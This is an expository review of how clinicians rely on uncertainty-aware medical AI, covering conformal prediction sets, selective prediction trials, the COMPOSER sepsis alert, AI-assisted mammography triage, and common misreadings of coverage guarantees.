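Some quantities are hard to cover with a conformal interval because past cases don't show their true values. Hospitals record how long each patient stayed, but nobody observes that a patient's risk of a stroke was 12%, only whether the stroke happened. An interval of "8% to 16%" around that risk therefore can't have the ordinary coverage guarantee for individual patients. For doses, records show what the doctor gave, which may not have been the best dose, so an interval calibrated on them would cover what doctors usually prescribe.

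### Errors in the reference diagnosis

Every measure of reliance depends on knowing when the AI was right. If the reference diagnosis is wrong, a doctor who correctly agrees with the AI can appear to over-rely on it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor follows it in all 90 and in three of the ten where it is wrong. She follows 30% of its wrong advice. If the reference diagnosis is mistaken in five of the cases where the AI was right, the AI seems wrong in 15 cases, and she seems to have followed it in eight of them, or 53%.

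Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference labels can matter. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. They scored the same answers twice, first against the labels in a public database and then against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

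The panel considered 23 of the 50 images too unclear to diagnose. With the original labels, students had followed wrong advice in 15.6% of all assisted answers. Dropping the unclear images reduced this to 11.4%, and using the panel's diagnoses for the rest further reduced it to 7.8%. The apparent benefit of AI also fell, from 4.9 percentage points to 2.4, and was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the unclear images, where the AI's advice had moved students' answers towards the database's labels.

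The panel wasn't necessarily closer to the truth than the people who had labelled the database. Its members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and they tended to see more disease than the labellers did. It is safer to conclude that estimates of over-reliance can change by half depending on which experts decide the correct answers. The students had no medical training, but the same scoring problem would affect studies of doctors.

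Agarwal and colleagues took more precautions against labelling errors than most. Five specialists judged every X-ray, and the researchers repeated the analysis with different thresholds, with other radiologists' opinions and with only the clear cases. In the tuberculosis study, a single radiologist drew all the reference outlines. In conformal prediction, labelling errors enter the calibration set, so 90% coverage means that the set contains the recorded diagnosis 90% of the time, even though that diagnosis may be wrong.

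### Effects that change with use

How a clinician uses an AI system in the first week may not predict how she uses it over the first year. She may stop checking its answers, grow tired of its false alarms, or learn where it tends to go wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

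They propose measuring several effects at the same point in time. Suppose that after ten weeks, doctors who have never used an AI are right 75% of the time, compared with 82% for those who use it for the first time that day and 78% for those who have used it throughout. The immediate effect is then a gain of 7 points, and the habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of 4. A trial that compared only the long-term users with the doctors who never had AI would show a gain of 3 points but not the decline.

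Doctors who had used the AI for ten weeks but worked without it that day might be right only 71% of the time, 4 percentage points less than doctors who had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect. It can distort experiments in which the same clinician reads some cases with AI and some without. If using the AI changes how she reads the unaided cases, they no longer show how she would have read them had she never used it.

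To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi suggest having some clinicians use the AI throughout, others never use it, and the rest start or stop at different times. With the same number of clinicians, this design estimates the overall benefit less precisely.

Most of the studies of stated uncertainty were too short to detect changes of this kind. The pharmacists' sessions lasted about an hour. Agarwal and colleagues spread one part of their experiment over four sessions at least two weeks apart and found that the order of conditions didn't affect diagnostic quality. However, their radiologists weren't using the AI in daily work between sessions.

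Repeated use could matter even more for prediction sets, because they rarely omit the true diagnosis and a doctor may not find out when they do. After seeing many sets that seem right, she might check them less, but a short experiment would end before that happened.

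## Withholding uncertain predictions: a clinician trial and systems in use

A system can also withhold uncertain predictions instead of displaying its uncertainty. With this approach, called selective prediction, clinicians see the AI's output only where it seems reliable and decide the other cases themselves. It seems safer than showing a confidence score because clinicians can't follow advice they don't see. Researchers have mostly evaluated it by simulation. They collect answers from people and from a model separately, then combine them on the assumption that people would decide a withheld case exactly as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients.

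### A trial with 259 clinicians

The trial used cases from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnoses. For each case, the clinicians in the trial read the patient's history and test results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

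Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a working model's score, from 0 to 100, for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any prediction the researchers had judged potentially harmful. This applied to 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), and the table gives results for those 28 only.

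| Result | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but not treated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosed without having the condition (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |
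| Had the condition but not diagnosed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong advice made clinicians clearly less accurate. Withholding it restored nearly all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis and part of it in treatment decisions. But even with the advice withheld, about 11 more out of every 100 patients who needed a treatment went without it than when clinicians worked without AI.

The evidence for this harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was diagnostic accuracy, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but it was measured against the first three cases, which everyone did without AI, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could have contributed. In the randomised comparison between the two groups with AI, the rate of unnecessary treatment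 was 41% with withholding and 55% without it, while missed treatment was about the same. Jabbour and colleagues tested each group only against the no-AI cases, so they don't report whether the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

However, missed treatments did not fall. The model was wrong on about 90% of these 28 predictions, so patients who had the condition had mostly received a low score for it. Clinicians who saw those low scores failed to treat 41% of these patients, and clinicians who saw only that the model deferred failed to treat 42%, so withholding the prediction seems to have misled clinicians about as much as showing a low score.

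### Why silence may reassure

Suppose the model gives a breathless patient a score of 85 for pneumonia and 10 for COPD, and defers on heart failure. A clinician might assume that the tool would have flagged heart failure if there had been signs of it. Or she may take pneumonia as a sufficient explanation for the breathlessness and so think less about heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations. The second can arise only when a system shows some predictions and hides others. The researchers cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI, but participants in that experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none.

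The clinicians had been told what deferral meant, and before continuing they had to select the statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. One instruction may not be enough to change how people interpret a withheld prediction.

Experience with decision-support tools might help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was almost the same without AI (35%) and with withholding (37%). Among the 181 who hadn't, it rose from 30% without AI to 43% with withholding. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the trial to compare these groups.

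Withholding may still be worthwhile. On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw and which were 91% correct, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those with selective prediction. Weighted by how common the two kinds of prediction were, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions and 77% with selective prediction. A hospital would have to decide whether the extra correct decisions justify leaving more patients untreated. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

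A real system would also be worse at choosing what to hide. The researchers selected the 28 predictions by comparing the model's output with the known diagnoses, then added a little noise so that three of the 28 (about 11%) were correct. A hospital doesn't know the diagnosis yet, so it has to rely on the model's own uncertainty. If it withheld 28 predictions at random, about 21 would be correct, and a real system would hide between 3 and 21 correct predictions. Clinicians would lose some useful advice whenever it hid a correct prediction, and they could still be misled by the confident mistakes it showed.

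### A sepsis alarm that can decline to answer

Emergency departments at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) use a conformal method to decide when a model should withhold a prediction. Their system, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids can save patients, but sepsis is hard to recognise, and sepsis alarms are known to go off too often.

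Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe how COMPOSER works in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Every hour, COMPOSER compares a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details with two collections of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If that share is 5% or less for both collections, it labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score. Otherwise, a neural network estimates the risk of sepsis.

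The conformal step tests whether a patient resembles those the model learned from. It doesn't produce a list of diagnoses or guarantee how often the risk score is right. If the past examples were a random sample of similar patients, the test should reject only about 5% of new cases. COMPOSER rejected more because the researchers had picked examples with fairly complete data on which the model performed well. Across more than six million hourly predictions from two hospital systems, it labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours with sepsis.

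In those figures, hours with sepsis were less than half as likely to be indeterminate as hours without it, so the label is mild evidence against sepsis rather than neutral. A nurse who felt somewhat reassured by it would be right on average, but she could be badly wrong about a patient whose blood tests were missing.

Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. In the emergency departments of the second hospital system, the rate fell from 17.2 to 3.8 per 100 patient-hours. COMPOSER also differed from the simpler model in how it handled old measurements, so the conformal test may not explain the whole reduction. The share of alarms that were correct barely changed, at 13.4% compared with 13.0%. That is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in false alarms, unless true alarms also fell or the two measures count alarms differently.

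The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff could, for example, order more laboratory tests when data are missing.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two UCSD emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 sepsis patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the previous two years.

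When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose risk score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that she suspected no infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that she would notify a physician immediately. Low-risk and indeterminate patients triggered no alert. According to a UCSD researcher quoted by HealthITAnalytics, COMPOSER also sends no alert if other conditions explain the pattern better. So a nurse who received no alert couldn't tell from this whether the system had classified the patient as low-risk or withheld a prediction.

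The two departments together received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a physician in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without replying. These shares stayed much the same over the five months, so nurses showed no sign of tiring of the alerts.

In earlier tests, only about 20% of COMPOSER's positive predictions at this threshold were correct. If the same was true of the live alerts, nurses must have passed on many that did not concern sepsis. That isn't necessarily over-reliance, because calling a physician is a request for a second opinion, and about half of the false alarms in the 2021 study concerned patients who had a suspected infection or another serious problem. A physician would be over-relying on an alert if it led them to give antibiotics to someone who didn't need them. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients without sepsis,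 so their study doesn't show how often that happened.

The share of patients who received the full recommended package of sepsis care rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and the share who received antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%. Among patients with sepsis, those whose nurses said they would notify a physician received antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical health problems, the researchers' model predicts a wait of 7.7 hours if the nurse planned to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably call physicians about the patients who look sickest, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner anyway.

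The best-known result is a 17% relative fall in deaths. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17% comes from comparing the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same five months if COMPOSER had not been used. A higher expected rate is reasonable because the months were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. However, the estimated benefit of 22 lives depends heavily on that prediction, whose 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%. The fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

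A before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that came with it. The hospitals had spent six months preparing, and they surveyed and trained the nurses and gave them frequent feedback, all of which could have made staff more watchful for sepsis. The study also doesn't compare COMPOSER with the same alarm without its conformal test, so it can't show whether labelling cases indeterminate helped anyone.

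The COMPOSER study provides even less evidence about whether clinicians relied on the system appropriately. Judging that would require knowing what nurses thought before an alert appeared and what happened when COMPOSER missed a case. If staff came to be reassured when no alert appeared, patients whose sepsis it missed would have waited longer for antibiotics than similar patients did before December 2022. A rise in average quality of care, like the one the hospitals observed, could hide such a delay. The hospitals could check for it by running COMPOSER on the older records to find the patients for whom it would have raised no alert.

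### Sending uncertain cases to a second model

UCSD has since added another way to handle doubtful cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that went live in the same two departments in May 2024. If COMPOSER's risk score is 0.75 or higher, the alarm goes off as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A calculator then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the alarm goes off only if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

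Among 754 emergency visits in the first six weeks, both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% with the old version to 58.2% with the new one. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the new version's false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The study did not measure whether nurses responded differently to the alarms. They might reasonably trust an alarm more if it is right over half the time, but they might also worry less when no alarm goes off, even though the new version still misses nearly three in ten cases.

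For 73.2% of the patients with false alarms, the actual diagnosis was among the five that the calculator ranked highest. The researchers suggest that displaying that list might keep staff from fixating on sepsis, but they did not test this.

### Sorting head scans by risk

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, describes a method that sorts head CT scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups without showing anyone a prediction set. A hospital chooses targets, for example that at least 90% of the scans labelled high-risk should show a serious abnormality and at least 95% of those labelled low-risk should not. The method then uses local calibration scans to set the two cut-offs that separate the groups. A radiologist could read the high-risk scans first.

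On stored scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, leaving 14% of scans in the uncertain group cut false positives from 233 to 8. But on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with special care, only 87% to 94% of those the method classed as low-risk were free of abnormalities, depending on the version, which was below the 95% target. The method had learned its cut-offs from routine radiology reports, which probably missed some abnormalities and so made low-risk scans look safer than they were.

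Radiologists would be less likely to notice such a failure if they gave low-risk scans less attention. The test involved no working radiologists, so it doesn't show whether they would give those scans less attention.

It is unclear whether any hospital routinely shows prediction sets to its staff. In COMPOSER and this triage method, clinicians receive an alert or a sorted list of patients and do not see the conformal calculation.

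### Dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

Breast screening could use uncertainty to save radiologists' time. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center, who used 41,469 past examinations to simulate letting a model decide some cases alone. The model estimated the probability of cancer for each examination and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the model's decision was final; otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

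The researchers set the thresholds on half the women and tested them on the other half. The AI alone decided 38% of examinations. Together, the AI and the radiologists would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under standard reading. The AI would have made about 19% of the recalls without any radiologist seeing the images.

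For the uncertain examinations, the study used decisions radiologists had made between 2003 and 2018, when they were reading everyone's mammograms, so it didn't test whether they would read differently under the new arrangement. They would then know that the AI had been unsure about every examination they saw. They might take this as a warning and recall more women, although cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8). Recalling one more woman per 100 uncertain examinations would raise the overall recall rate from 23.6 to about 30 per 1,000.

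Radiologists would also see a higher proportion of hard cases, because the AI would have dealt with many of the obvious cancers and clearly normal breasts. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results, and dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. Radiologists might concentrate better with fewer examinations to read, or tire sooner because so few are easy. According to RSNA, Verboom thinks a prospective trial should test how much reading time the method saves. Verboom also told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the figures would differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

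Other simulations make the same assumption about readers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tested 11 ways of dividing 122,969 Norwegian examinations by the AI's suspicion score, which is different from its certainty. Treating the lower-scoring half as normal would have halved the reading and lowered the cancer detection rate only from 0.61% to 0.60%.

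The assumption is riskier when radiologists check cases that the AI has already cleared. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a simulation of liver cancer screening, the best of four strategies had radiologists review images in which the AI had found nothing, and it cut the workload by 54.5%. The simulation assumes that radiologists catch the AI's misses as well as they would without it. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, mammogram readers were much worse at catching cancers the AI had missed than they would have been without it.

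Evidence from working screening programmes is more useful here because it includes any changes in behaviour. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists’ Mammography Workload* describes a Danish programme that used to have two radiologists read every mammogram. After the change, one senior radiologist read those the AI classified as likely normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to AuntMinnie, the study compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Recalls, false positives and workload fell, and the programme found more cancers.

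The rise in detection may be partly due to timing, since women in the later group had gone a median of 993 days since their previous screening, compared with 845 in the earlier group. Tumours had longer to grow, so radiologists would probably have found more of them anyway. The longer gap doesn't explain the fall in recalls as easily. In the Danish system, a radiologist still read every examination, unlike in the Dutch proposal. AuntMinnie mentions a prospective study from March 2026 in which radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms, and the results suggested that this may be safe. Both programmes sorted women by their risk of cancer, so neither shows how radiologists would read a set of examinations chosen because the AI was unsure.

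## What clinicians say about sets, and how the guarantee is misread

Few clinicians have used a prediction set, so most of their opinions about sets concern hypothetical tools. For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Charles Lu and colleagues interviewed a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow from a large hospital system. From these interviews they identified two uses for sets: ruling out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, and ruling in a critical condition.

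### Ruling a condition out or in

Stroke is an example of ruling out. If a clot caused the stroke, doctors can give tPA, a drug that breaks up clots. If bleeding caused it, tPA makes the bleeding worse, so doctors order a CT scan first. They need a set that excludes bleeding, such as {clot, no stroke}.

A prediction set that leaves out haemorrhage is reassuring only if the sets rarely leave it out for patients who have one, and average coverage doesn't ensure that. A hospital would need a separate cut-off for haemorrhage, calculated only from past patients who had one. For 99% coverage, it would need at least 99 such patients.

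The other use came from emergency triage. One clinician wanted software to identify patients who are almost certainly normal, so that the doctor can discharge them without waiting for a radiologist. For that purpose, the set must contain only "normal". Lu and colleagues also proposed ruling in critical conditions, so that doctors treat those patients first. The set {collapsed lung, pneumonia} would do this, because both conditions need prompt care. The set {collapsed lung, normal} would not rule in a critical condition, though it might still justify moving the patient up the queue.

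They tested both uses on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. For malignant lesions, the sets usually contained the true diagnosis. The researchers generously counted this as ruling it in, even if the set also listed harmless conditions. For the other lesions, they counted a success if the set contained none of the 11 malignant conditions, which happened less than 20% of the time. With so many possible labels, a set long enough to reach 90% coverage will often include a cancer, so sets like these would spare few patients a biopsy.

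### What clinicians ask for

The radiologist in these interviews didn't want to see 83% or 87% on the screen and preferred a few categories, such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". The neuroradiologist and the neurologist thought that software should sometimes hide low-confidence predictions. But a feature that clinicians ask for can still mislead them. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw that the model had deferred left about as many patients untreated as those who saw its misleading scores.

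A more recent complaint is that AI always gives an answer. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had used AI in their practice. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist said, and the researchers report that this point recurred. The physicians thought AI could be most valuable in the grey zones of diagnosis, but they also trusted it least there. A long prediction set would partly address the complaint by showing that the model could not narrow the diagnosis to one label, but the interviews were about AI tools in general.

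*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with ten AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years. The radiologists wanted heat maps, confidence levels and an uncluttered screen, so they might not welcome a list of eight diagnoses. They also wanted to know which findings the software was good and bad at, which a single coverage figure can't show. One AI expert warned that doctors need to learn what a confidence percentage means, because a high score doesn't guarantee that the heat map marks the right place.

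Several of the radiologists said they read the X-ray, form a diagnosis, look at the AI's output and then return to any point of disagreement. Automation bias would be rare if everyone worked this way, but interviews are only evidence of what people believe they do. When experienced mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment used AI, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did unaided. Some of the Thai radiologists were also less confident about their colleagues, and one said that newly graduated doctors tend to trust AI output without question.

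Surveys reach more people but have the same limitation. Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening*, asked US primary care clinicians what a screening tool should tell them. The most common choice was a recommended time until the next test (52% for colonoscopy, 39% for mammography and 37% for lung scans), and other options included a five-year probability of cancer. This favours showing a recommended action over a set, but only 99 of the 733 clinicians invited gave usable answers. Their preference also doesn't show that they would know when to reject the recommendation.

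*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to showing clinicians a set. In it, 42 nurses gave their views on the display of a system that uses motion and door sensors to detect urinary tract infections (UTIs) in older people at home. The display showed a band on a scale from "No UTI" to "UTI", rather than a list of diagnoses. The nurses rated the conformal bands as clear and trustworthy, and disliked bands from a simpler method. However, the conformal bands were a third as wide on average (0.20 of the scale, compared with 0.60), so the nurses may just have liked narrow bands. One wrote that a smaller range would make the tool more attractive for diagnosis.

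A narrow band is better only if it contains the truth as often as a wider one, and there is reason to doubt that these bands do. The stated guarantee is a 90% chance that the band contains the point representing the truth, which is 0.25 for no infection and 0.75 for infection. But the method centres each band on the point for the model's predicted answer, and a band of average width can't reach the other point. Such a band therefore misses whenever the model predicts the wrong answer, and the underlying model was right on only about 69% of test days.

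The bands are also easy to misunderstand. A nurse who sees one running from 0.65 to 0.85 will probably read it as a 65% to 85% chance of infection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. One nurse wanted the marker at the far end of the scale when the system was certain, but a narrow band centred on 0.75 doesn't reach that end. Earlier contact with nurses might have exposed these problems. The survey asked only for opinions, not for decisions about patients.

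Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers that applied conformal prediction to clinical problems other than image analysis. They concluded that most of the work had little or no input from practising clinicians. One project used the records of 6,387 patients with severe abdominal pain to predict which of nine conditions a patient had, but its researchers reported no further study of whether the output was useful in a clinic.

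### Four misreadings

The first misreading, which even specialists make, is that the 95% guarantee applies to an individual patient. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient whose set is {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, and they take this to mean that he has B or D "with 95% probability". In their skin-lesion paper, Bhattacharyya and colleagues present the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised care.

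The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many patients. Suppose a skin clinic has 800 sharp photographs and 200 blurred ones. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 784 of the sharp photographs (98%) and 166 of the blurred ones (83%), so overall coverage is 95%. A doctor looking at a blurred photograph should expect the set to contain the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and what she knows about the patient may raise or lower that figure.

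In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman collects errors of this kind from medical papers. She also criticises some sceptics for the opposite mistake of writing as if no conformal method could guarantee more than average coverage overall. The separate cut-off for haemorrhage is one way to do better.

People may also assume that a set with one label is 95% certain because the coverage target is 95%. This assumption can be far off when there are only two labels, as in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study with an 80% coverage target. Each patient's set contained "responder", "non-responder" or both. If 60 of 100 patients get a single label and coverage is exactly 80%, all 20 misses are among those 60, because a set with both labels always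 includes the right one. An oncologist who applied the 80% figure to the single labels would expect one in five to be wrong, but one in three would be.

A third mistake is to treat a diagnosis as excluded because it isn't in the set. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on language models answering clinical questions, gives an example with a cut-off of 0.65, which leaves out every option with a probability below 35%. Suppose such a model gives a breathless patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 34% of a clot in the lung and 6% of heart failure. The set contains only pneumonia, but a doctor would still consider a clot. A set also can't contain a disease that isn't among the model's labels, however obvious it is to the doctor.

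A longer set means that the model couldn't separate the labels well enough to meet the coverage target with fewer of them. It doesn't necessarily mean that the patient is sicker or the disease rarer. A mild rash may get four labels because several harmless rashes look alike, while a massive haemorrhage may get only one because it is unmistakable on the scan.

Researchers' choices also affect how many labels a set contains. In the lung cancer study, they chose 80% coverage partly because a target of 90% or 95% would have given many more patients both labels. They also showed both labels whenever neither passed the cut-off, so an oncologist who sees both can't know whether both outcomes are plausible for that patient or the patient fits neither.

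### One unlucky calibration

A doctor who avoids all these mistakes may still rely on a wrong coverage figure. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to the common claim that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. The guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets, but a hospital is likely to calibrate once and use the same cut-off for every new patient.

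The risk is easy to calculate for ten calibration cases and a 90% target. The standard rule sets the threshold at the ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10th smallest score, which is the largest of the ten. Real coverage is the share of future patients whose true diagnosis scores no higher than this threshold. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten calibration scores are in the lowest 85% of scores across all patients. Each score has an 85% chance of being in that range, so the chance that all ten are is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The chance of coverage below 75% is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

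The formula that Kladny and colleagues give extends this to larger calibration sets:

| Calibration cases | Chance that real coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

Kladny and colleagues checked this on images of colon tissue with nine possible labels. With ten cases in each calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as calculated.

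A hospital with more cases can guard against low coverage by using a stricter cut-off. With 50 cases, the standard rule uses the 46th smallest score. Using the 49th instead would give real coverage of at least 90% with about 97% of possible calibration sets, but the prediction sets would be longer. Kladny and colleagues exempt methods designed this way from their criticism. With ten cases, though, the standard rule already uses the largest score, and the only stricter option is to list every label.

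These numbers apply separately to each cut-off, so a hospital with 5,000 past scans but only ten haemorrhages has ten calibration cases for haemorrhage. Repeated observations of the same people also provide less information than the same number of observations of different people. The smart-home system had about 42 days for calibration, all from the same eight homes.

### Meeting the target without flagging uncertain images

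A large calibration set doesn't ensure that prediction sets get longer when they should. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) tested a model that names the organ in small abdominal CT images. A widely used conformal method, tuned to keep sets short, reached 93.2% coverage on 17,778 images against a 90% target. But it gave more than one label for only ten images, and four of those ten sets missed the right organ.

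Ten images are too few to establish a failure rate. The other 17,768 are more worrying, because about 1,200 of them were given a single label that was wrong. The model's first choice was already right for 93.2% of images, so the method could exceed its target while almost never signalling uncertainty. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports similar results. Its sets nearly always had one label and reached 94.2% coverage against a 95% target, so coverage mostly reflected the model's ordinary accuracy.

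Octadion and colleagues propose choosing the method's settings so that short and long sets have similar coverage. This produced 1,244 sets with more than one label, of which about 94% or more contained the right organ, and it reduced wrong single labels to about 700. Some of the improvement reflects higher overall coverage, which rose to 95.7%. They write that the 90% then "applies to every patient", which repeats the first misreading, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that no method can guarantee coverage at every set size without further assumptions.

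They also tested a simpler conformal method, which missed the target, covering only 80.5% of the CT images and 73.0% of a collection of pathology images. The researchers had thousands of images to divide between tuning and calibration, so an unlucky draw probably wasn't the cause. The calibration and test images may have differed, which would break the exchangeability assumption.

Coverage also doesn't show whether the other labels in a set are sensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared sets with the labels four experts gave to 438 images of cervical cells from a hospital in rural Kenya. Each expert labelled every image as normal, a low-grade abnormality, a high-grade abnormality or an artefact, and they often disagreed. Ideally, a set would list the labels that at least one expert had chosen.

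The sets matched the experts' labels exactly for about a third of the images. With a 95% target, 18% to 37% of the labels in an average set were ones that no expert had chosen, depending on the model and the conformal method. The sets also left out 21% to 32% of the labels that experts had chosen. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the single label that most experts agreed on. Exact agreement is also a strict test, since a fifth expert might have added another label. But a doctor shouldn't assume that a colleague would take every label in a set seriously.

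Set size did better, reflecting how ambiguous an image was in 58% to 93% of cases by the researchers' measure. A large set may therefore be a useful sign that experts would disagree, even when it lists the wrong alternatives.

One of the three conformal methods reached only 89% to 93% coverage against a target of 95%. A change in the mix of cases may partly explain the shortfall, because high-grade abnormalities made up 9% of the test images but less than 4% of the calibration images.

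Hagos and colleagues also tested the three models on images of bone marrow, which were not in their training data and fit none of the cervical categories. The sets grew longer for only one model. When the researchers added noise to the cervical images, the sets grew for a different one. Hullman warns about medical papers that describe conformal scores as measuring how unusual a new patient is. The usual score comes from the model's probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to one category even when an image is unlike any in its training data. The Belgian radiologist's complaint could therefore apply to prediction sets too. A hospital that wants a warning about unfamiliar patients needs a separate check, such as the one COMPOSER applies before it gives a risk score.
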